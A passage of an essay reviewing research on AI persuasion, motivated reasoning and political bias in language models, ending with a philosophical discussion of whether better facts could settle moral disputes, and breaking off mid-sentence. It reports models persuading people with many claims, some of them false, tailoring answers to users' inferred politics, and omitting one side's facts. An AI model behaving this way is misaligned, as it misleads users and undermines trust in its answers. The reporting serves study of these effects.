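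Most participants remained believers. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. A participant who moved by the average amount in the first experiment, from 80.5 to 69.6, went from odds of about 4.1:1 to 2.3:1. In effect, she treated the whole conversation as evidence that was 1.8 times as probable if the theory was false as if it was true, which is very little for a theory as weak as a faked Moon landing. People respond to counterevidence, but these averages don't show that they give it full weight.

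Accepting facts from an AI also doesn't make people better at judging facts for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to classify news items as real or fake over a month. Participants did 21% better with an AI system's help, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. Each person judged only a few new items at a time, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

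### Beliefs that friends share

If people hold a belief to stay in good standing with their group, evidence should move them less when the group shares the belief. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants before the conversation whether people close to them had expressed agreement with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did.

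The average effect for everyone was 13 points, so beliefs that friends share may be harder to change. The trend was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fairly large reduction in the effect to a slight increase. The conversation lowered belief by 9.8 points among people who called the theory very important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among everyone else, but this difference could also be due to chance.

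Like Coppock's experiments, these results rule out only a strong version of identity-protective cognition, in which people give unwelcome evidence no weight. The question about friends also measured agreement, not what people would lose by disagreeing. Unlike the refinery worker, a man whose brothers all think the Moon landing was faked may lose nothing by changing his mind.

The experiments provide little evidence on claim B, that reasoning skill enlarges the effect of values. More educated participants changed their minds slightly less, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. In one of the 2024 experiments, people who described themselves as willing to revise their beliefs changed their minds more, but they gave that description about twelve days after the conversation. Neither education nor self-described open-mindedness is a test of reasoning.

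### Why so many facts persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied policy attitudes rather than conspiracy theories, which are mostly claims about what happened. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model, and rated it again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues, and randomly gave the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade.

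Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising agreement by 10.6 points compared with a control group. Telling it only to be as persuasive as it could raised agreement by 8.3 points. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than this second instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and exchanges personal stories. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

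If people mainly resist facts that threaten their values, presenting a policy in terms of those values should have persuaded them more than listing evidence. The models may have been bad at moral reframing, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that facts have little effect on political attitudes.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that led the model to make more such claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim.

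*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and found a similar result. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted attitudes by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

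Making more claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little. A long list might make the case look strong, even to someone who doesn't take in the details. Or a model that makes 37 claims might be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, which would fit Patrick Liu's finding that counterarguments work best against the belief a person calls central. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

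The conspiracy experiment is compatible with this, even though the model was just as effective when it wrote half as much. Writing less cut the number of claims only from about 26 to 18. At 0.3 points per claim, that should have shrunk the effect by about 2.5 points, which is much less than the experiment could detect.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In the experiments with 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of nearly 467,000 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. However, changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

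The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift attitudes by 15.9 points. In those conditions the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes Rand, who worked on the study, as saying, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that models were more persuasive when more of their claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share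 of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the comparison with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since those who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

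A listener can be misled in this way even without a motive. Suppose she starts at even odds on some question, can't check the claims she reads, and treats each one as very slight evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.02. After 25 claims on one side, her odds are about 1.6:1, or 62%, whether the claims are true or false. Someone who measured only her change of mind couldn't tell whether she had learned something or been misled.

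*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) shows that AI can push people in opposite directions. In its election experiments, voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris raised the share who said they would vote for her by 3.1 percentage points compared with the model arguing for Donald Trump, which raised his share by 2.2 points. In Canada and Poland, the effects were between 6 and 10 points for both candidates.

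Facts mattered here too, though less consistently. Costello and colleagues describe the models as much less persuasive in Canada and Poland when they couldn't use facts. But the supplement to the election paper shows a clear drop in the models' effect on voting intentions only for Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader. Support for him rose by 7.2 points after conversations with facts and by 2.5 after conversations without them.

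Choosing a president depends on values as well as facts, so neither candidate is simply the correct choice. But a method that moves people towards whichever candidate the researchers pick can't be relied on to move them towards the better-supported view. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who discuss the results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, warn that models can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when instructed to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025).

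In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers set up the model to argue for what the evidence usually supports, so the people it persuaded mostly ended up closer to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### Do opposing camps move closer together?

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied conversations closer to ordinary use, since most people who discuss politics with a chatbot haven't asked it to change their minds. They assigned about three-quarters of 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals with one of six models, which acted as discussion partners, and the rest to chat about travel. They compared the results with four earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens read balanced material, discussed the same proposals in small groups and questioned experts.

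Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after AI conversations as it had after human deliberation. Deliberation had also reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gap barely changed after the AI conversations, growing by 0.03 points.

Hewitt and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison between parties. The deliberative polls also involved different people in earlier years, so the comparison with them isn't randomized. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that models may tell users what they want to hear, while fellow citizens with opposing views do not.

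A chatbot can bring people's opinions closer together if instructed to. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) gave a chatbot arguments for moving Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on support for Ukraine. Polarization was about 20 percentage points lower than in a comparison group, and some of the difference remained a month later. However, the comparison group talked to a chatbot instructed to make people more confident in their existing opinion, so some of the difference may come from that chatbot entrenching people's views.

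Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared an AI with paid human persuaders and a page of text containing the same arguments. Each reduced polarization by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them. The experiment had no untreated group, and Walter had excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement towards it might have happened anyway. Moving towards the midpoint also doesn't necessarily mean becoming better informed. In the Ukraine experiment, the midpoint was to keep support at its current level, which is a policy position rather than a fact.

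### Actions and moral judgments

Changing people's opinion of a cause doesn't necessarily get them to act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

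The conditions that changed attitudes most differed from those that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

These correlations compare experimental conditions, not people, so they don't show whether participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign. With so few conditions, the analysis could also have missed a moderate correlation. But further analyses suggest why one effect might occur without the other. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it, so an AI can get people to act without changing their minds.

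Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change moral judgments directly. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Participants then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their judgment, and four with one that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above the midpoint of 5, and for a stricter view if it was below.

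Ratings that the chatbot tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes lasted two weeks among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of the comparison scenarios stayed about the same. The effect on how much punishment people wanted was smaller and inconsistent.

Unusually high and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and this could explain the result because the chatbot always pushed in that direction. The comparison scenarios can't easily reveal such drift because their average rating was already near the middle, so upward and downward changes would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but the result needs repeating with a chatbot that sometimes argues for a more extreme judgment.

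They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because the participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it.

The average effects of these conversations are below.

| Outcome | Experiment | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Costello and colleagues, second experiment | 13 points out of 100 |
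| Agreement with a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues, with instructions to use facts | 10.6 points out of 100 |
| Intended vote | Lin and colleagues, three countries | 2 to 10 percentage points |
| Signing a petition | Hackenburg and colleagues, two experiments | 13 to 20 percentage points |
| Judgment of immorality | Teng and colleagues | 1.25 points stricter or 0.5 more lenient, on a nine-point scale |

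These numbers are not directly comparable across outcomes, because the conspiracy experiments included only people who leaned towards believing the theory, and so had plenty of room to change their minds, while many participants in the policy experiments already agreed with the model. Among those who initially disagreed, AI conversations raised agreement with a policy by an average of 15.2 points, about as much as they lowered belief in conspiracy theories. These results give no sign that factual beliefs are easier to change than policy attitudes.

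Lin and colleagues measured vote choice and the likelihood of voting, the petition researchers measured attitudes and signatures, and Teng and colleagues measured judgments of immorality and punishment. None of them measured both a factual belief and a moral verdict that depends on it, so we can't estimate from their results how much a change in the belief changes the verdict. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence on claim C, that correcting a fact leaves the moral verdict largely in place. Teng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a verdict can change without anyone correcting a fact, but they didn't check whether the chatbot had changed what participants believed about the scenario.

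### Party and trust in the AI

People might find unwelcome facts easier to accept from an AI, because it doesn't obviously belong to any group. But those who think technology companies are on the opposing side might dismiss whatever their chatbots produce.

Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people to test whether the conversations worked better on those who trusted AI more. The conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories by another 2.1 points for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Still, among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group. Costello and colleagues also cite an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025), in which the conversations worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Greater deference to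 machines than to people therefore can't explain much of the effect.

In their second experiment, the effect was 4.5 points smaller for Republicans than for Democrats, but the margin of error runs from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger. The result is therefore compatible with either no difference between the parties or a large one. In Walter's experiment on Ukraine, the chatbot was equally effective with liberals and conservatives. These results are about how far people changed their minds, and the parties could change their minds equally even if one trusted AI less.

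Some participants who weren't persuaded complained that the AI wasn't trustworthy or objective. Their distrust may have made them resist, or they may have disliked the conclusion and then looked for a fault in the source. The researchers asked for these explanations only after the conversation, so they can't tell which happened.

People who know that an AI is arguing for one side may still change their minds. According to Nature Asia, voters in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted despite a similar warning. But people may react differently when they suspect a hidden bias. A Republican might listen with interest to a chatbot that openly argues for Harris, yet distrust one that claims to be neutral if he thinks its makers trained it to favour Democrats.

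None of these experiments randomly varied whether participants thought the AI leaned left or right. Researchers could show everyone the same correction and tell some people that the model usually favours their own party, others that it favours the opposing party, and others nothing. If the correction worked less well on people who were told the model favours the opposing party, that wouldn't prove they were protecting their identity, because distrusting a source can be reasonable.

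### Conversations outside a paid study

Participation in all these experiments was voluntary, and in most of them the researchers paid participants. Conversations in the comparison with human experts lasted a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend that long on a dense political argument with an AI. People who would do so may also differ from everyone else.

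Most of the studies tested only one short exchange, and its effects may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might have more lasting effects, or people might tire of them or learn to choose an AI that shares their views.

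The participants also gave their answers in private. If the refinery worker became more worried about climate change during one of these conversations, his colleagues wouldn't find out. The experiments remove the social penalty that is supposed to keep him from changing his mind. They therefore show that he can respond to evidence when nobody he knows is watching, but not whether he would keep the new belief after a week at work.

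Few of the issues were central to people's moral identity. Conspiracy theories, voting systems and a manager's favouritism are unlikely to matter to most participants as much as abortion matters to a committed campaigner. The 707 British issues included immigration and other divisive subjects, but an average over all of them is weak evidence about the people for whom one of those issues is a matter of conscience. Velez and Liu let participants choose the issue, but participants read the model's arguments as fixed text rather than conversing with it.

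## Tests of language models for the same bias

Participants in these conversations mostly couldn't check what the AI told them, so it matters how well the AI judges facts. A language model has no coworkers or party, and so no standing in a group to protect, but for other reasons it could still treat facts much as a partisan does.

A model might read the gun-ban table correctly more often when the table shows that the ban works than when it shows that the ban fails, for several reasons. The model may be imitating a liberal Democrat because someone told it to answer as one. It may be agreeing with a user who mentioned that she is a liberal Democrat, because training has made it inclined to agree with users. Or it may have no information about the user but have picked up the assumption that gun bans work from most of the text it learned from, or from most of the people who rated its answers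 during training. The last two are default behaviour rather than role-play, so they can affect anyone who asks a model an ordinary question.

### Models told to be partisans

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Saloni Dash and colleagues (2025) gave models personas, which are short descriptions of a character to play, with traits such as political affiliation or gender. The models then did tasks that included the gun-ban table. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the results as evidence that a persona can bias a model in ways that resemble human motivated reasoning.

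Personas can also affect which sources a model relies on. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, all released by 2024. Each model was assigned political views and then learned about several sources. Each source agreed with the model on politics either 80% or 20% of the time, and was right about a meaningless pattern in sentences either 80% or 50% of the time. When choosing between an accurate source with opposing politics and an inaccurate one with similar politics, the models chose the like-minded source at least 70% of the time. People make the same mistake in the experiment that Borah and colleagues adapted.

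In another of their experiments, four copies of a model, all playing Democrats or all playing Republicans, discussed whether a news item was true. Their verdicts were less accurate after the discussion. This doesn't show that the assigned party caused the drop, because four copies with no assigned party might also become less accurate after a discussion.

Giving a language model a political role doesn't always make it much less accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) describes two AI fact-checkers, one built to lean left and the other to lean right, each restricted to certain web sources. The left-leaning one labelled between 88% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the study and on whether the headline was true, and the right-leaning one between 80% and 91%. The paper attributes each one's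 accuracy partly to its sources.

Role-play experiments may also show what people think partisans are like, rather than how partisans reason. A model that misreads a table when told to be a Republican may be imitating a stereotype. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models given a demographic label answered more like outsiders describing a group than like its members. In the paper's own tests, models given only a short description of a partisan poorly reproduced how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Models given a long invented life story, written as an interview, produced answers up to 87% closer to the human ones.

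Larger models seem to change their answers more when they play a role. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave 200,000 personas to seven open models and had them take the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a two-dimensional map. The smallest models' answers covered 14% to 35% of the map, and the largest models' answers covered up to 49%. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled more content as hate speech when it played left-wing characters than when it played right-wing ones, whichever side the content attacked. Larger models showed a more complicated pattern that the researchers call "ideological defensiveness".

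These results resemble claim B, that skill enlarges the effect of values, but a simpler explanation is that larger models are usually better at imitation and so can produce a wider range of characters. In addition, Bernardelle and colleagues measured opinions with the Political Compass Test, which has no correct answers.

In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models from 2024 how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings from left- and right-wing personas differed by less than 0.1 points on plain tweets, but by a full point on tweets that used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear. A persona described only as a typical social media user rated the loaded tweets lower than the plain ones. The loaded tweets probably also took clearer sides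 in the war, which would give a partisan persona more to agree or disagree with.

### Human experiments repeated without a persona

Pate and colleagues tested whether models show motivated reasoning without an assigned persona. They repeated four published experiments with ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku from 2024 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025. In one of the original experiments, people read about an American energy law and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position. The models received the same text and instructions.

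The models' answers didn't follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared people's and models' average ratings across the versions of each experiment, using a correlation that is 1 when the two sets of ratings are in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. The same model scored −0.26 in an experiment on oil drilling and immigration. Many models also declined to answer, and only three of the ten gave enough answers to be compared on all four experiments.

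We would expect this result from a model without a persona, because it has no party loyalty. Telling a person that she will have to justify being a Democrat reminds her of a loyalty she already has. The result also doesn't show that the models are unbiased, because the four experiments measured support for policies and ratings of arguments. None included a factual question with a correct answer, like the one about the gun-ban table.

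The two papers don't conflict on models' default behaviour. Dash and colleagues found the human-like bias in models with personas. Pate and colleagues didn't find it in models without them, and conclude that any motivation a model displays may depend heavily on its persona. But in one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic profiles, and the answers still didn't follow the human pattern. That is harder to reconcile with Dash and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that the profiles together represented the whole sample of the original study, so opposite shifts from left- and right-wing personas could have cancelled out in the average. Another is that a persona's politics may affect how a model interprets a table about guns without affecting its answers about carbon nanotubes.

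### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The refinery worker is under similar pressure, since his coworkers reward him for what he says. But he has reason to keep saying the same thing because he has only one group to please, while a sycophantic model changes its position whenever the user does.

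Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of a stated opinion. They wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models released between late 2024 and 2026 to comment on them. Prompts described the user as one of nine American political types, such as "Committed Conservatives", gave a first-person opinion with no clue to who held it, did both, or did neither. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

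All 13 models shifted their responses towards the politics they inferred from the user's identity, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (correlation −0.76). The table gives the distance between each model's responses to right-wing and left-wing users, and to right-wing and left-wing opinions.

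| Model | Effect of the user's identity | Effect of the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5 argued against the opinions users expressed, so its behavior is hard to describe as pleasing them. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, it still moved 6.9 points to the right, and GPT-OSS-120B did much the same. These models seem to have relied on a stereotype of the user rather than on what she had said.

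Fu and colleagues scored comments for political stance rather than accuracy, but they also had the judging models note whether a comment left out one side's facts, which could give a user a one-sided picture even if every sentence was true. The judging models found such omissions in 9% of comments when the tested model knew nothing about the user, 20% when it knew her identity, 28% when it knew her opinion and 39% when it knew both.

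The measured sizes of these effects may be unreliable. The instructions presented the task as providing an analysis for a user with the background described, which comes close to asking for a tailored answer. When people rated 100 of the comments, their scores correlated at only 0.63 with those of the judging models.

Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a political persona of their own. The persona often changed a model's initial stance, and for DeepSeek V3.1 it explained about a quarter of the variation in stance. But in all five models it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion then moved the answer. Imitating a partisan and accommodating a user therefore seem to be largely separate effects.

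Accommodation can extend to questions of fact. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) tested two models available by mid-2025 on questions whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. Both models were more likely to give the answer associated with liberals to women than to men, and to Hispanic users than to white users. They were more likely to give the conservative answer to Black users than to white users. Older users also got more conservative answers.

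### What a model assumes about an unnamed user

Studies of political slant usually give a model a questionnaire and no information about the user, and most find that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that these questionnaires also measure sycophancy. They tested GPT-4o from 2024 and five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share rose to between 85% and 93% when the user said she was a progressive Democrat, and fell to between 14% and 43% when she said she was a conservative Republican.

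Törnberg and Schimmel also prompted the models to guess who was asking the questions. In 94% of responses, the guess was a researcher, pollster or academic. On 30 of the most divisive questions, 75% of responses indicated that the questioner wanted the Democratic answer. The models' usual lean to the left might therefore result partly from tailoring answers to an assumed academic questioner.

The large move to the right shows that the default lean isn't a fixed position, but the evidence about the imagined academic is weaker. A model might pick the Democratic answer as the one the user wants simply because it rates that answer highest itself. Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest to the right, but this would happen for any cause of the shift if the models all ended up in roughly the same place.

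A model's political lean on questionnaires may also be a poor guide to its concrete decisions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and found that they agreed most with left-wing members of parliament and least with right-wing ones. This pattern did not predict how the models voted on real referendum proposals. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, both progressive and conservative.

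### Accuracy by the direction of the truth

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested factual accuracy without giving the models a persona or a description of the user. They gave 20 models, from GPT-4o mini (2024) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), causal questions drawn from papers in leading economics and finance journals. For each question, the model had to say whether the effect the paper studied was positive, negative, absent or mixed.

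The researchers picked questions on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers. On the minimum wage, for example, the market side expects an increase to reduce hiring, and the intervention side expects employment not to fall. In the 878 cases where the published result matched one side's expectation, it matched the intervention side 57.7% of the time and the market side 42.3%.

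Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the correct answer favored the intervention side. On average they got 70.3% of those questions right, compared with 59.8% when the correct answer favored the market side. The gap was widest on health care, at 20 points, and almost absent on trade, at 1 point. The overall gap was still 9.5 points when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty.

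A model could produce this gap without favouring either side. Imagine one that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the intervention side 57.7% of the time because that is how often the literature supports it. Then

share right when the truth suits intervention = k + (1 − k) × 0.577

share right when the truth suits markets = k + (1 − k) × 0.423.

If k is 0.3, these come to 70.4% and 59.6%, almost exactly the averages that Lee and colleagues found:

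| | Imagined model | All 20 models | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the truth suits intervention | 70.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Right when the truth suits markets | 59.6% | 59.8% | 64.1% | 51.9% |

The prior-belief objection applies here too, because the gap comes from an expectation about how results in economics usually turn out. Matching the questions for difficulty doesn't remove the effect, because the same expectation affects the model's answers to all of them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the expectation might be slanted, since economists choose what to study and journals choose what to publish.

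The direction of the errors is a better test. The imagined model would wrongly give the intervention answer as often as the market answer. In the real models, errors towards intervention outnumbered errors towards markets by 2.3% of all errors in the closed models and 7.3% in the open ones. That suggests a slant on average, though much smaller than the ten-point gap in accuracy.

Some of the bias comes from the later stages of training. Lee and colleagues compared two Qwen 3 models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Before tuning, the errors of both models were nearly balanced. Afterwards, both models were more accurate overall, but their errors towards intervention outnumbered the others. The difference was 9.6% of all errors in the larger model and 16.9% in the smaller one.

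Not every developer's training has this result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were slightly more accurate when the correct answer favoured markets, but the differences, of 0.4 to 3.3 points, could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues found that the newest models in their sample generally leaned less towards intervention than older ones. The questions didn't identify a user, but if Törnberg and Schimmel are right, a model might still have responded as if an academic were asking. The experiment therefore can't completely separate an inherited slant from a tendency to tailor answers to the user.

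## Whether better factual knowledge would let an AI settle moral disputes

Suppose developers removed the slant from their models and built an AI that judged the evidence about guns, executions and the climate better than the people who argue about them. One might hope that it could end many of the arguments:

1. Many moral disputes contain factual premises that the parties dispute.
2. An AI could know those facts better than the parties do.
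3. The parties would accept the facts from the AI.
4. Once they agreed on the facts, their verdicts would converge.

So an AI with better factual knowledge could settle many moral disputes.

We can grant the second premise for the sake of argument. It has some support, since people in Rani and colleagues' study were better at telling real news from fake with an AI system's help. The other premises are less secure, and how much the argument needs each of them depends on what "settle" means.

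### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Ethics and Language* (1944), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief when they hold incompatible views about how things are, and in attitude when they favour incompatible things. A union official and a manager who argue about whether workers ought to earn more disagree in attitude. If they disagree only because the official thinks the cost of living has gone up and the manager thinks it hasn't, price statistics could end the argument. But the manager might oppose the raise whatever the statistics showed. Stevenson thought that science could resolve an ethical disagreement only to the extent that the disagreement in attitude came from a disagreement in belief, and he didn't assume that it always does.

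Some later moral realists were more hopeful. They held that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they had to explain why people disagree about them, and factual error was a convenient explanation. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, writes that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. In his view, goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, so we learn about it much as we learn about societies, partly from natural experiments in history. He thinks people could recognize the peculiar wrongness of slavery only after seeing, in the first limited democracies, how political equality benefited those who had it.

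In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) defines a person's good as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. An AI that knew more medicine than Lonnie could tell him something about his own good.

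Brink (1984), in *Moral realism and the sceptical arguments from disagreement and queerness*, argues that people can in principle resolve genuine moral disputes by coherentist reasoning. This takes much more than factual knowledge, because people must adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases, as well as their factual beliefs, until they all fit together.

Boyd's claim also gives the hopeful argument limited support because he counts theological questions among the nonmoral issues. A Catholic and an atheist who disagree about assisted suicide may agree on the medical facts, and an AI would have to establish whether God exists before Boyd's prediction applied to them. Someone can accept that an AI could know more than we do about handguns without accepting that it could establish this. Boyd also expects some moral questions to have no determinate answer, and he thinks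 class interests distort moral inquiry so badly that some disputes may be impossible to resolve in a given society.

### Three senses of "settle"

A mathematician settles a question by finding the right answer. A mediator settles a dispute by getting the parties to agree, whether or not they agree on anything true. A judge settles a case because she has the authority to decide it, and her ruling stands even if both sides go home unconvinced. The four premises do different work in each sense:

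| Premise | Finding the right answer | Producing agreement | Having authority to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The dispute contains disputed facts | The right answer must depend on those facts | The parties' verdicts must depend on them | At most a reason to consult the AI |
| 2. The AI knows the facts better | Needed | Not needed, if the parties think it does | Not enough: expert witnesses don't replace judges |
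| 3. The parties accept the facts | Not needed | Needed | Not enough: believing an adviser isn't consenting to obey it |
| 4. Their verdicts converge | Neither needed nor sufficient | Needed | Leaves less to decide, but confers no authority |

Resistance to evidence is a problem for the third premise, and so for agreement, but it doesn't change what the right answer is. If a handgun ban is right only if it prevents assaults, then whether it is right depends on its effect on assaults, even if many residents refuse to look at the figures. Research on motivated reasoning therefore doesn't show that facts are irrelevant to morality, because finding the right answer is a separate task from getting people to agree on it.

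An AI could also bring two people to agree without bringing either of them closer to the truth. In the persuasion experiments, false claims were associated with changes of mind about as much as true ones were.

### How many disputes rest on facts

The philosopher Nicholas Smyth is the main critic of the first premise. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance* (2019), he argues that factual ignorance explains very little of the moral disagreement that should trouble a realist, and that philosophers who appeal to it rarely offer evidence. One of his targets is Ralph Wedgwood, who traces Aristotle's defence of slavery to the false belief that non-Greeks were so mentally inferior that slavery was good for them. Smyth would reply that Aristotle may have said this, but that doesn't show the belief led him to accept slavery.

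Smyth's first argument is that many disagreements that seem factual are really moral. People who argue about abortion often agree that it is wrong to kill a person but disagree about whether a fetus is one. The two sides share no neutral definition of "person", and people apply the word partly according to what they already think one may do to a fetus. Smyth thinks "human" often works in the same way. The twelfth-century abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. He was addressing Jews directly and arguing with them, so he can't have thought that they lacked the intelligence that separates people from animals. His complaint was that they denied the divinity of Christ, which they did, so teaching him biology would not have resolved his doubt.

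His second argument is that people often adopt factual claims to support a verdict they already hold. For example, a man says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease. If we convince him that they don't, he will probably still want to exterminate them, because his motive is disgust.

Smyth puts rough numbers on this. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues hold that intuition produces the great majority of moral judgments. Smyth supposes, conservatively in his view, that it produces 75% of them and that factual beliefs produce the rest. If we pick two opposing beliefs at random, then

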